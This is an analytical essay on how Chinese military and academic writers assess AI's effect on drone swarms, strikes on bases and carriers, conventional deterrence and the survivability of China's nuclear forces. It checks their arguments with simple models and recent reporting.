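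The chip shortage also affects military work. Some authors in Bresnick's review pointed to weaknesses in the computing behind systems that combine data from different sensors. Nearly all the articles in the review predate the 2022 controls. Hsieh lists American technology containment among the reasons China still lags behind the United States in military AI.

### Why civilian strength may not become military strength

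A country with excellent commercial AI can still have mediocre military AI. A company that makes the world's best chatbot may have no recordings of American submarines, and without suitable recordings its engineers will struggle to train a model to recognise one. The navy has to collect the recordings with underwater sensors, and Chinese authors consider those sensors inadequate.

Communications are another difficulty. Some writers in Bresnick's review said it was often "impossible" to send information from a military platform to a data processing centre in real time. If an enemy jams a ship's link to a distant data centre, the ship can't use the powerful model there and has to rely on a smaller one running on its own computers. This is one reason a shortage of advanced chips may matter less for individual weapons than for intelligence analysis or planning, where the PLA can use large data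 centres far from the fighting.

The parts also have to work together, so several Chinese authors wanted device makers, network suppliers and users to test their products separately, then connect them and test the whole system. A company can repair commercial software after customers complain, but a missile crew may not get a second chance if two systems label the same ship differently.

China tries to ease the transfer through military-civil fusion, a national policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. Yuan thinks this gives the PLA an advantage, because private companies hold much of the most advanced AI and cumbersome purchasing procedures have kept the Pentagon from making full use of Silicon Valley. America's military lead may therefore be smaller than its lead in commercial AI suggests. But the strikes on Iran suggest that slow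 procurement has not kept AI out of American operations.

China may not need to catch up in every area. Kania notes that since the 1990s the PLA has sought "trump card" weapons (杀手锏) that exploit weaknesses in American battle networks, and expected it to approach AI the same way. For that purpose, a Chinese model only has to be good enough to help a missile or drone find a carrier or an air base within range of the Chinese coast, even if its American counterpart is better.

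## Sensing, drone swarms and strikes on bases and carriers

*人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"; Jia and Wang, 2020) explains step by step how AI could help an armed force destroy such targets. Jia Zifang taught international relations at China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang Dong taught it at Peking University, whose *Journal of International Studies* published the article. They conclude that AI will make war between China and the United States less likely, because each will be better able to cripple the other's forces.

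They are sceptical of grander claims about AI, which they see as a data-processing tool that is strong at tasks with clear rules and measurable goals. They call it an "enabler" (赋能器) of existing networked forces, and think it inaccurate to compare the move to intelligentized war with the earlier move from mechanized to informatized war. This view conflicts with the official vocabulary, although they expect a great deal from the weapons.

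### Cheaper units, looser networks, faster decisions

Jia and Wang start with single units, such as a drone or a fighter. Modern sensors turn images, sounds and radio signals into digital data, and finding a target in that data is similar to image recognition, which neural networks excel at. They cite an American exercise of October 2017 in which an MQ-9 drone hunted submarines. Buoys sent sounds to the drone, which relayed them to a ground station. The station sent back a search plan that an algorithm had worked out from the signals. Jia and Wang expect such a system to patrol without a break and cover a larger area than a crewed aircraft could.

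Their other main example is electronic warfare. A traditional jammer has fixed responses to radars its makers knew about. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has paid for systems that learn to recognise an unfamiliar radar and devise a response during the fight.

AI also makes units cheaper, mostly by saving time. The F-22 fighter entered service about 15 years after its prototype first flew, and training a qualified fighter pilot takes about five years and costs $3 million to $11 million. A short war would end before a country could replace either. But once engineers have trained an AI pilot, they can copy it into every new drone. ALPHA, a University of Cincinnati program that beat experienced pilots in simulated air combat in 2016, could run on a $35 computer. In 2020 another program beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 in a DARPA simulation.

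These results somewhat overstate what the technology can do. The program that won in 2020 had its opponent's exact position, which a real drone would have to determine with its own sensors. Jia and Wang also concede that a drone still needs an engine, controls and weapons, which limits how much better software can lower its price.

Cheap drones would then make the network less dependent on key nodes. Armies once passed information up and down a hierarchy. Digital forces share it more widely but still rely on key nodes, which Jia and Wang divide into surveillance and communication equipment, command centres, and the platforms that fire weapons. A carrier or a large base can be all three, which makes it the most valuable target. A swarm of drones that coordinate among themselves has no such node. If the enemy shoots down some of the drones, others with the same functions can take over.

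Finally, Jia and Wang expect AI to speed up the whole OODA loop, especially the decision. A modern fighter's radar and data links can build a picture of the battle faster than its pilot can act on it, so the human becomes the bottleneck. A force that repeatedly finishes the loop first leaves its opponent reacting to situations that have already changed.

Faster processing of satellite data helps a strike on a carrier by shrinking the area to be searched. A ship moving at 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so half an hour after a satellite detects it, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If software cuts the delay to six minutes, the circle shrinks to about 28 square nautical miles, one twenty-fifth of the area. This helps only if the satellite was overhead and the software identified the right ship.

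### What numbers are worth

Jia and Wang use Lanchester's square law to argue that large numbers of cheap drones would greatly increase a force's firepower. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the law during the First World War. Suppose Red has R units and Blue has B. Each Red unit destroys r Blue units per minute, and each Blue unit destroys b Red units per minute. The losses are then:

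dR/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −rR

As the fight goes on, rR² and bB² fall at the same rate, 2rbRB per minute, so the difference between them stays constant. The side with the larger value at the start wins, and if the values are equal, the two sides wipe each other out. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

A force of 200 drones, each with an effectiveness of 1, has a strength of 200², or 40,000. A force of 100 crewed aircraft has a strength of 10,000 times the effectiveness of each aircraft, so each must be four times as effective as a drone for a draw. If the aircraft are only twice as effective, their strength is 20,000 and they lose, with about 141 drones surviving. Even if they are four times as effective, the drone force costs less if an aircraft costs more than twice as much as a drone.

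This growth in firepower is quadratic, though the article calls it exponential (指数级). As a force grows from 100 drones to 200, 300 and 400, its strength rises in the ratio 1, 4, 9, 16. Exponential growth with the same initial fourfold jump would give 1, 4, 16, 64. Adding drones brings large gains, but much smaller ones than "exponential" implies.

The law also rests on assumptions that a real attack may not meet. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) sets out three: both forces are exposed, every unit can aim directly at the enemy, and neither side receives reinforcements. A fight between two swarms in open sky might come close to meeting them, but a drone attack on an air base would not, since parked aircraft can't shoot back and the base's air defences may be able to reach only some of the drones at a time.

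Historical data offer little support for the square law. Lanchester thought modern weapons had made numbers more important, because many guns can fire at one target while only a few swordsmen can reach one opponent. If so, outnumbering the enemy should have given a greater advantage in the twentieth century than before. The Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies historical combat data, compared battles from 1600 to 1900 with those from 1904 to 1991 and found no significant change in how the ratio of forces related to the ratio of losses. Drones may behave differently from soldiers, who take cover and retreat, but the square law can't be assumed to hold for them.

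Counting how many attackers the defence can stop is more useful for analysing a strike on a defended ship. Suppose a ship and its escorts can shoot down 50 drones before they run out of time or ammunition. An attack by 40 drones gets none through, one by 60 gets 10 through, and one by 120 gets 70 through. Doubling the attack from 60 to 120 drones therefore gets seven times as many through. Jia and Wang note that the Soviet navy prepared to overwhelm American carrier groups this way in the 1970s and 1980s, but had to build large numbers of costly, specialised ships and bombers. They expect drones to make the same tactic affordable.

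### Recent evidence on swarms and defences

Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, simulated an attack of this sort in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*. In their first scenario, one swarm flies at a valuable target, such as a ship, and a second swarm takes off from the target to intercept the first. The attackers try to fly around the defenders, and both sides shoot at each other. Drones are destroyed at random, with odds that depend on the range and firing rate of the weapons. The defenders win only if no attacker survives.

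Clark and colleagues ran the simulation with many combinations of numbers and weapons, and derived a formula for the smallest defending swarm that would succeed. In their scenarios, performance could change sharply at thresholds that simple calculation often could not predict. The curves were mathematically simple, but their exponents could be hard to guess in advance, whereas Lanchester's square law fixes the exponent at two. A navy that planned its swarms by the square law alone could therefore buy too few drones or too many.

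Jia and Wang wrote that existing defences had no sufficiently cheap way to stop a swarm. They also thought it a mistake to use swarms against other swarms instead of sending them straight at key nodes. The simulations bear on both claims, because a defending swarm may be a cheap enough defence for a carrier or base. If it works, the attacker will have to fight it before reaching the node.

In a second scenario, drones search an area while some of them are lost, and a finding counts only if it gets back to base. Clark and colleagues found that letting nearby drones share data changed how performance depended on swarm size and loss rate. If a drone shares its findings before it is lost, other drones can still bring them back. Jamming the links between drones could therefore do a swarm a lot of harm without destroying any drones, even if the swarm has no central node.

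All these results come from models, as Clark and colleagues point out, and still need testing against real drones. The most striking recent attack on air bases did not need a swarm in Jia and Wang's sense. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and hit bombers parked in the open. According to Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, the operation used as many pilots as drones. It confirmed that cheap aircraft can damage very expensive targets far behind the front, but it provides little evidence about whether drones can organise such an attack themselves.

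According to Yuan, China is working on uncrewed ground, underwater and aerial vehicles, as well as robot dogs that run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yuan also quotes an assessment by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul that China has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor underwater activity, and hopes to track American submarines around the globe. Better sensors at sea would also ease the shortage of underwater data that Chinese engineers complained about a few years ago.

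### Why better weapons might keep the peace

Jia and Wang think physical limits will keep carriers and large bases from becoming obsolete for the foreseeable future, even if swarms can do without a centre. Small drones can't cross an ocean and fight at the other end, so a great power still needs carriers and airfields. A long-range radar needs a large antenna and a lot of power, which a small drone can't carry. The force as a whole therefore still depends on a limited number of large targets, although AI makes the front line more resilient.

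Their central claim is therefore that AI strengthens conventional deterrence between China and the United States and makes the balance steadier, though they expect it to have little effect on nuclear deterrence. They argue that both countries can already find and hit each other's key nodes in the western Pacific, and that such attacks are hard to stop. In a war each would destroy the other's nodes, both networks would fail, and both countries would suffer losses they could not accept. Because both know this, neither attacks. AI strengthens this deterrent by making the nodes easier to destroy.

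Even without drone swarms, AI can already help combine reports from many sensors into a single picture of the battle that can guide weapons such as anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic missiles and the newest fighters.

Jia and Wang call this balance fragile and rate it less stable than the nuclear standoff between Washington and Moscow after the 1960s. Deterrence also requires each government to convince the other that it would use its weapons. One remaining danger they mention is that a country whose conventional forces are steadily declining might gamble on its nuclear advantage.

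### Bases and carriers in the western Pacific

The argument treats the two countries as equally exposed, but China could use airfields and truck-mounted missiles on its own mainland, while the United States would have to rely on carriers and a limited number of airfields in places such as Japan and Guam. If a carrier stayed out of range of China's missiles and aircraft, its fighters would have to refuel in the air to reach Taiwan. If AI made every node on both sides equally easy to hit, the United States would probably lose more. The shared vulnerability that is supposed to deter both countries could therefore also help China offset American power.

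American research on air bases supports this. In *Concrete Sky* (Hudson Institute, January 2025), Walton and Shugart warn that American airfields face the threat of severe Chinese attack. According to Breaking Defense (2025), they found that China has added many runways since 2010 and now has more than 3,000 aircraft shelters, enough for the "vast majority" of its combat aircraft. They described American efforts as modest. *The United States Can't Afford to Not Harden Its Air Bases* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) calculates that the concrete China used to harden its air bases could pave a four-lane highway from Washington to Chicago.

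Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's 'Aircraft Shelter Gap' with China Creates a Flaw in Deterrence* reports that China has built hundreds of hardened aircraft shelters in about a decade, while the United States has built a handful. Asia Times reports that the United States has added only two since the early 2010s, but it overstates the gap by describing all 3,000 Chinese shelters as hardened. In the passage quoted in Defence Connect's *Hard nut to crack*, that total also includes unhardened single-aircraft shelters, which would give much less protection.

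Walton and Shugart think China could "neutralize" the American aircraft and fuel stores at Iwakuni, which The Japan Times (2025) describes as arguably the most important Marine Corps aviation facility in Japan. They call American airfields in general "highly vulnerable to small strikes" and expect most aircraft losses in a war to occur on the ground.

All these accounts rest on the work of the same two researchers. But *Assessing Progress on Air Base Defense*, a separate RAND study by Zeigler, Phillips and colleagues (2025), also found that air base defences have not kept pace with the threat, although the weakness is well known. Neither study's findings depend on AI. China could attack these bases with its current missiles, and AI would mainly help it choose targets, time the attack and add cheap drones.

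Shelters also matter against drones, because a cheap drone carries a small warhead that can wreck a fighter in the open but may do little to one under thick concrete. Many American aircraft are unprotected, so drones would have an easier time destroying them than Chinese aircraft. Runways, fuel tanks and radars would remain exposed on both sides. Walton and Shugart conclude from China's building programme that it expects heavy attacks on its own airfields, which fits Jia and Wang's view that both forces have vulnerable nodes.

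China's advantage has limits. The United States can build shelters too, or spread its aircraft over more airfields. An attack on Iwakuni would be an attack on Japanese territory and could bring Japan into the war. If China tried to invade Taiwan, its troopships would have to cross roughly 100 miles of open water, where they would be as exposed as any American carrier. Cheap drones favour whichever side can stay close to home and wait for the other's ships to come into range, so they would help Taiwan resist a landing as well as help China keep American forces away.

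### The advantage of firing first

Vulnerable nodes can either discourage a war or tempt a government to start one. Suppose China and the United States each had 100 equally good aircraft at bases near Taiwan, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 60 of the other's on the ground. The attacker would then have 100 aircraft against 40. Under the square law, which is an imperfect model, their relative strength would be 10,000 to 1,600, or more than six to one. This would make a crisis less stable, because a government that expected war anyway would have a strong reason to strike first and would know that its opponent did too.

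If both sides had shelters, so that a surprise attack destroyed only 20 aircraft, the attacker's advantage would fall to about 1.6 to one. A first strike becomes less attractive when nodes are protected and more attractive when they are easier to destroy, which is the trend Jia and Wang welcome. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Walton and Shugart think the present gap in shelters gives the PLA a destabilising first-mover advantage, because a surprise attack could cripple American air power on the ground.

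Jia and Wang would answer that nobody wins such an exchange, because both networks would fail. But their own account of key nodes makes this less certain. If a network stops working once it loses those nodes, a successful first strike might also prevent an effective reply. Deterrence would then depend on which forces survived. Many would, including submarines, truck-mounted missiles and bombers based outside the region. A first strike would therefore still be very risky, though it might look better than waiting to be hit.

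Many theorists think war is more likely when attack is easier than defence. In a footnote, Jia and Wang dismiss this idea as outdated in the information age and irrelevant to the strategic balance. They don't explain why it would no longer apply, and according to the theory, nodes that are hard to defend would make war more likely. Other Chinese authors still find the idea useful. Yuan cites a 2024 article by Guo Cuiping and Liu Meijun on how military AI reshapes the balance between offence and defence.

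A Chinese counterargument from 2021, about military stability between China and the United States, is that the weapons improvements Jia and Wang expect to strengthen deterrence could weaken it. The argument is based on game theory, in which rivals cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other many times, since each can punish the other later for cheating. Second-strike forces support deterrence in the same way, because they guarantee at least one more round after an attack. More precise and efficient weapons can reduce the expected number of rounds. If one strike might decide the conflict, the threat of later punishment deters less, and neither side can be sure what the other intends, however friendly it sounds.

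According to the same counterargument, AI can be destabilising whether it works well or badly. A model trained on peacetime data may be unable to tell a bluff from the start of a real attack. If commanders cannot see how the system reached its judgement, they may trust it too much or ignore it when it is right. Jia and Wang's reasoning does not account for this problem. The deterrence they describe works only if both governments understand how vulnerable they are, and a faulty system could lead one of them to believe it could win quickly.

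AI could also have some benefits under the 2021 argument. War games that use it could show leaders how a crisis might unfold and how much harm a rash decision would do. That would support Jia and Wang's conclusion if the games showed both sides losing, but weaken it if they showed that whoever fired first would win with few losses.

### Swarms that could retaliate

Jia and Wang speculate that future swarms might survive the loss of most of a country's key nodes and keep fighting without support from the main network. They could then attack the enemy's remaining targets, including civilian infrastructure, in a limited conventional version of a nuclear second strike. An attacker could no longer escape punishment by destroying the victim's bases and command centres, which would answer much of the objection about firing first. Jia and Wang present this as a long-term possibility that depends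 on military doctrine and the ethics of war as well as technology, and they note that strikes on civilian targets might escalate the conflict.

Another difficulty with the idea is that the United States would find it easier than China to build this kind of deterrent. Jia and Wang acknowledge that distance and energy limit what drones can do. Drones launched from Japan, Taiwan or ships nearby could reach China's largest coastal cities, while the American mainland is thousands of miles from any Chinese base. Chinese swarms could punish American forces and allies in the western Pacific, but ships or submarines would have to carry them across the ocean to threaten American cities.

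Swarms that can keep fighting after losing contact with their commanders are useful for retaliation because an enemy cannot stop them by destroying a headquarters. For the same reason, their own government might be unable to call them back after agreeing to a ceasefire.

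## Whether AI could expose China's nuclear forces

Jia and Wang think AI will leave nuclear deterrence almost unchanged, but many other Chinese authors fear that American AI could find the missiles China would need for a second strike. The two groups disagree partly about the technology and partly about how much of its nuclear force China would have to lose before deterrence weakened.

### How an attack might work

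AI would help an attacker most against mobile launchers, because the main difficulty is finding them. A missile on a truck has little protection, but the truck can drive away or shelter in a tunnel. Silos are fixed, and satellites can photograph them during construction, so an attacker only has to hit them hard enough to destroy them.

The attacker would begin by combining data from many sensors. One satellite might photograph a convoy, another might detect it through cloud by radar, and a listening station might pick up its radio. A single sensor produces too many false alarms, because missile launchers resemble other heavy trucks, which are far more numerous. If, for example, 100 launchers shared the roads with 100,000 similar trucks, software that classified each vehicle correctly 99% of the time would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary trucks, so only about one alarm in eleven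 would be real.

If a second, equally accurate sensor checked the flagged vehicles, and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, about 98 launchers and 10 other trucks would remain flagged. About nine in ten alarms would then be real. A good decoy could fool both sensors at once, so the actual gain would be smaller.

The attacker then has to get the launcher's position to a weapon before that position is out of date. A ballistic missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from the United States to China, and a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 20 kilometres in that time. The attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and correct the missile's course, or use a weapon that was already close. A Chinese analysis translated by Su and Yuan describes unmanned systems that could attack hidden nuclear launchers as they found them.

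Missile defences would have to stop any missiles the surviving launchers fired. According to the same analysis, deep learning could help the defences detect and track incoming missiles faster and decide which to shoot at first.

### The Chinese warnings

The fear of such an attack predates the current interest in AI. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts have long worried that "non-nuclear strategic weapons" (非核战略武器) could threaten the country's nuclear forces. One analyst it cites argues that American advances in detecting, tracking and attacking missiles weaken mutual vulnerability.

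Luo Xi applied this worry to AI in a two-page 2019 article in the magazine *World Affairs*. In Jia and Wang's summary, Luo argued that autonomous weapons could give an attacker a greater advantage in the first round, and that better reconnaissance reduced the victim's ability to retaliate. Luo also thought that software that assists commanders could speed up a war and make escalation more likely.

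*The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, a chapter by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a fuller account. Saalman (2019) translated it in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a collection of East Asian views. Cai argues that AI could make nuclear forces much less able to survive an attack by linking sensors, recognising targets automatically and guiding weapons in the last part of their flight. She expects the effect to be greater on China and Russia because they rely mainly on mobile intercontinental missiles. But she calls the technology needed extremely difficult to develop, and thinks better monitoring could sometimes build trust by making each side's forces more transparent.

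Cai cites a 2018 RAND report by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn for its forecast that AI is likely to break down the nuclear balance by 2040. Jia and Wang cite it for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that missing data and deliberate deception make nuclear forces hard to track.

Cai, drawing on earlier work by Feng Shuai, adds that AI might help a country estimate how likely its rival was to retaliate and how much damage the retaliation would do. The country with better AI would have more options in a crisis, and its rival's threats would become less credible. Huang Zhong (2020), of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, expected the country leading in AI to be more willing to use strategic nuclear weapons, or threaten to. A country losing a war fought with intelligent weapons might turn to tactical nuclear weapons to gain a local advantage.

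The newer articles make much the same case about the United States specifically. According to Yuan, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argued in *Global Review* in 2025 that American surveillance using AI could detect China's land- and sea-based launchers. They argued that long-range conventional or nuclear weapons could then destroy the launchers, and that AI gave American missile defences more accurate early warning. Buckley's review found the same worry.

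The warnings have continued for at least seven years, but that doesn't show that the United States can do what they describe. Most of the reasoning is about what the technology might make possible. Outsiders can't easily test that reasoning, since Washington would have good reason to keep secret any success in tracking Chinese launchers.

### Jia and Wang's objections

Jia and Wang accept that AI could in theory improve reconnaissance against nuclear forces, but they object that software can only process signals that a sensor has received. Their example is a hypersonic weapon, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. If China built one that flew low, reflected little radar and gave off little heat, existing American radars and infrared satellites would not detect it, so better software would have no signal to process.

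Finding a missile would also not be enough to destroy it. A drone with a conventional warhead cannot break open a hardened silo, and a drone with a nuclear warhead would be less effective than an ordinary ballistic missile. Drones would struggle to find and destroy every launcher hidden in mountain tunnels deep inside a large country. A limited number of underwater drones would likewise struggle to find and destroy missile submarines in the open ocean.

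Jia and Wang see similar limits on missile defence. To shoot down a missile soon after launch, drones would have to be near the launch site, which could be far inland. Later in its flight the missile moves too fast for drones, so the defence still needs powerful interceptors. AI could help those interceptors recognise their targets, but it would not make them cheaper or the whole system much more reliable.

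Fewer Chinese authors may have made this case than it appears. Su and Yuan attribute the sceptical view to "some experts" and illustrate it with three translated passages. The Chinese text of two matches Jia and Wang's article, and the third repeats much of the article's wording, so the passages are poor evidence of a large sceptical camp.

### Which objections still hold

The point about missing signals is sound, but it applies only while a launcher stays hidden. A launcher that leaves its tunnel to train or fire produces heat, tracks and perhaps radio traffic. AI can sometimes detect a signal too faint for older software, and the United States can add sensors. Jia and Wang's example concerned the American sensors of 2020 and missiles already in flight, so it is little evidence about launchers on the ground.

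Tunnels still offer good protection against drones, especially in the Chinese interior. An attacker might not have to search them, because it could watch the entrances or block them with accurate missiles, trapping the launchers inside. But it would have to know where all the entrances were, and China could dig more.

Cai described China as relying mainly on mobile missiles before the country built its three new silo fields. Silos matter much more now. Jia and Wang are right that conventional drones cannot destroy them, but American nuclear missiles might. Cai also mentions that AI could make it easier to destroy them with precise conventional weapons. The United States would need about 640 nuclear warheads, more than a third of those it has deployed, to aim two at each of the 320 or so new silos. Many of these may be empty, so AI might help an attacker more by working out which ones hold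 missiles than by finding the silos.

Interceptors still face physical limits, but better target recognition could matter more than Jia and Wang suggest. If a missile releases one warhead and nine decoys, a defence that cannot tell them apart needs ten interceptors to shoot at all of them. Software that could identify the warhead would reduce that number to one. China could respond with more convincing decoys or with hypersonic weapons, whose manoeuvres make their paths hard to predict.

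China's nuclear buildup has weakened one of Jia and Wang's arguments. In a footnote, they pointed out that China had only about 290 warheads and had never sought the ability to destroy the United States or Russia completely. They took this restraint as evidence of China's confidence that its weapons would survive an attack. China now has more than twice as many warheads. By the same reasoning, its leaders have become less confident, unless they now want the weapons for something else. Jia and Wang also thought a country with a reliable second strike would not need to launch on warning, but the Pentagon reports that China has begun building the capability to do so.

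Their case is strongest against the claim that AI could find and destroy every Chinese nuclear weapon. Their opponents need to show much less, because missile defence might intercept the few weapons that survived a strike, and a Chinese leader might be alarmed long before the number of surviving weapons fell to zero.

### How many launchers would survive

A simple calculation shows how important the last few launchers are. Suppose China has *n* launchers and an attack destroys each one independently with probability *p*. On average, *n*(1 − *p*) survive, and the chance that none survives is *pⁿ*. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of either country's capabilities.

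| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would leave ten intact on average and have almost no hope of escaping retaliation. Raising that chance to 99% would cut the average number of survivors to one and give the attacker a better than one-in-three chance of escaping retaliation. AI could therefore make little difference for years and then have a large effect.

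Missile defence can have a similar effect even if the first strike does not improve. In the earlier case, an attack destroys each launcher with a probability of 90%. If each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, and the defence stops each warhead with a probability of 80%, an average of two warheads get through instead of ten. The chance that none gets through is 13%, compared with one in 38,000 without the defence.

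### Shared weaknesses and doubt

These figures hold only if each launcher's chance of survival doesn't depend on whether the others survive. But launchers of the same type may share radios, camouflage and rules about when to leave their tunnels. If American software learned to recognise one of these shared features, it might find most of the force at once.

Suppose there is an even chance that the United States has discovered such a weakness. If it has, it can destroy each of 100 launchers with a probability of 99%; if it hasn't, the probability is 81%. On average, ten launchers still survive an attack, but the chance that none survives is now about 18%. Chinese planners could estimate the average correctly and still greatly underestimate the danger of losing every launcher.

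The attacker's systems can also share a weakness, because a trick that hides one launcher from a recognition model may hide every launcher of that type. One author translated by Su and Yuan expects countries to disguise or redesign their mobile launchers and to contaminate the data used to train an opponent's AI. So even if advisers promised an American president 99% success, the president could not rule out that dozens of missiles would survive.

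Leaders in the two countries would also see the same odds differently, so a force large enough to deter the United States can still be too small to reassure China. If each of 100 launchers independently has a 99% chance of being destroyed, there is a 63% chance that at least one survives. An American president who ordered the attack would be risking a city, or several if the surviving missile carried more than one warhead. A Chinese leader might still find the 37% chance of losing every launcher intolerable.

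Doubt could therefore change China's behaviour even if the United States never acquired a reliable first strike. Another passage in Su and Yuan's collection argues that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence without destroying its basis, simply by weakening the credibility of retaliation. Cai describes a similar "psychological anxiety effect", in which uncertainty about an opponent's AI feeds suspicion and arms racing. She also warns that a country might use nuclear weapons because it feared losing them.

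Ordinary military operations could create the same doubt. Jia and Wang quote a warning by Tong Zhao and Li Bin about American underwater drones, which could threaten both Chinese attack submarines and those that carry nuclear missiles. Even if the United States were targeting only the attack submarines, China might conclude that its nuclear deterrent was in danger and respond forcefully.

In his Brookings essay, Li explains that China once protected its small nuclear force through "quantitative ambiguity", keeping secret how many weapons it had so that an attacker could not be confident of destroying them all. As American detection improved, this secrecy was no longer enough, and China developed mobile and submarine-launched missiles. Now it is Chinese planners who have to guess how many of those missiles American sensors and software can find.

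### Does this explain the nuclear build-up?

Zhang, who attributes the build-up chiefly to worry about survival, argues that China has always designed its nuclear force around its main adversary. China's early leaders thought a small force would be enough. In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities in the 1980s, it stopped enlarging the force and stopped producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that warheads need.

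That force had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, which was nearly an ally at the time. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. American counterforce weapons and missile defences then made the old force look inadequate.

AI is unlikely to have been the original cause of the build-up. Zhang dates the decision on the scale of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. AlphaGo was only beginning to draw the PLA's attention to AI at the end of that period, and Luo's and Cai's warnings did not appear until 2019. Better sensors, accurate missiles and missile defences had already given China reason to worry. AI may since have given China's leaders a reason to continue, or to build more than they first intended, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other technologies.

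The build-up would help against the danger that Chinese writers describe. In the table, increasing the force from 100 launchers to 300 cuts the chance of total loss from 37% to 5%. The increase would help less if all 300 shared the same weakness, so it makes sense to have different kinds of weapon too. Kristensen and colleagues report that China is building more Type 094 missile submarines and a new class, the Type 096. A flaw that exposed trucks would not expose these submarines. China has also given some H-6 bombers a nuclear mission with an air-launched ballistic missile, but the bombers fit this reasoning less well because they are easy to find at their airfields.

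Many people in Washington explain the build-up differently. According to Zhang, some American officials and analysts think China wants nuclear parity with the United States, while others think it wants to coerce its neighbours or prepare for a limited nuclear war. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a forecast that China "may achieve parity within the next four or five years".

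Parity within five years is implausible. China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year to match the American stockpile of 3,700, while the Pentagon's forecast for 2030 implies about 95 a year. To own as many warheads as the United States currently deploys, China would still have to add 230 a year. Zhang considers parity impossible. China might still want it eventually, but the present numbers are weak evidence that it does.

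Coercion is harder to rule out as a motive because it would require many of the same weapons as deterrence. A secure second strike would protect China from nuclear attack, but it might also make Washington more hesitant to defend Taiwan. Chinese leaders could want both, and analysts cannot tell which matters more to them from the number of silos and submarines.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) looks at political causes and questions whether China still accepts its traditional, limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States. It cites China's growing interest in launching under attack and its declared ambition to build a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". Leveringhaus (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that China's nuclear experts have a diminishing role. If that is right, articles by Chinese specialists may show what they fear but not why the leadership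 approved more missiles.

Zhang's history suggests one way to test these explanations. If China is mainly concerned about survival, it should slow its buildup once its leaders trust that enough weapons would get through, as it did in the 1980s, but if it wants parity, it should keep building. Zhang expects the eventual size of the force to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that Washington builds. AI makes the test harder to apply, because Chinese leaders can count American interceptors but cannot see how well American software recognises their launchers.

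## Faster decisions and the danger of mistaken escalation

A launcher that American software has found is still useful if its crew can fire before the attack lands, so fears about being found lead to fears about having too little time to fire. AI could help both attackers and defenders act faster. That might help China offset American strengths in a conventional war, but in a nuclear crisis it might lead someone to act on a false warning before anyone discovers the error.

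### Why speed is attractive

Suppose one side, Red, needs four minutes to notice a change in a battle, decide what to do and do it, while Blue needs ten. Blue sees Red's aircraft heading north and sends fighters to meet them. By the time the fighters move, Red could have changed course twice, so Blue is responding to a situation that no longer exists. Jia and Wang write that if the gap is wide enough, the slower side can't keep up with the war and its whole system collapses. A force with inferior aircraft might therefore win by deciding faster, which is why speed appeals to people who want to offset US advantages.

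The United States is pursuing the same advantage. Akita (2026) writes in *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* that AI greatly shortened decision cycles in the American and Israeli attack, and that a mission took just over ten minutes.

Speeding up decisions helps less when other parts of an operation are slow. Suppose finding and identifying a ship takes 30 minutes, deciding to attack it takes 10 and the missile's flight takes 20, so the whole attack takes an hour. If AI cuts the finding and deciding to four minutes, the flight still takes 20, and the attack takes 24 minutes. If two of those minutes are a commander's review, removing it shortens the attack only to 22. Removing people helps little in a long-range strike like this one, but it helps much more when a ship is defending itself against missiles that are seconds away.

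### The 90-second claim

The two Academy of Military Science researchers thought AI could cut the time needed for an American nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

Neither Stanciuc nor *Al Bayan* (2026), an Emirati newspaper that also summarised the *New York Times* article, gives the study's title, method or data. Readers therefore can't tell whether the researchers ran a simulation, added up the steps in the process or took the 90-second figure from someone else, so on the public evidence it is only their estimate.

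The two accounts also differ on whose time would shrink. The one sentence Stanciuc quotes from the study is about the American process, while *Al Bayan* describes less time for nuclear decisions in general and a Chinese leadership that must choose between launching on warning and risking its whole arsenal. Missiles from the United States would still take about half an hour to reach China, however quickly a president ordered a first strike, so a faster decision would mainly hurt China if it let American forces hit a launcher before the launcher moved again. According to *Al Bayan*, the former State Department analyst Gerald Brown similarly warned the *Times* that Washington might become able to strike as soon as it detected Chinese missiles moving.

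If the United States were under attack, better software could give its president more time. For example, if missiles would land in 30 minutes and officers needed 12 minutes to detect and assess them, the president would have 18 minutes left. If AI cut the officers' work to two minutes, the president would have 28. The traditional range of 15 to 30 minutes probably reflects how long missiles take to arrive, which AI can't change, so a president who decided within 90 seconds would give up most of the available time. An average adult can read about 350 words in 90 seconds, which is enough to skim a summary and approve the recommended option.

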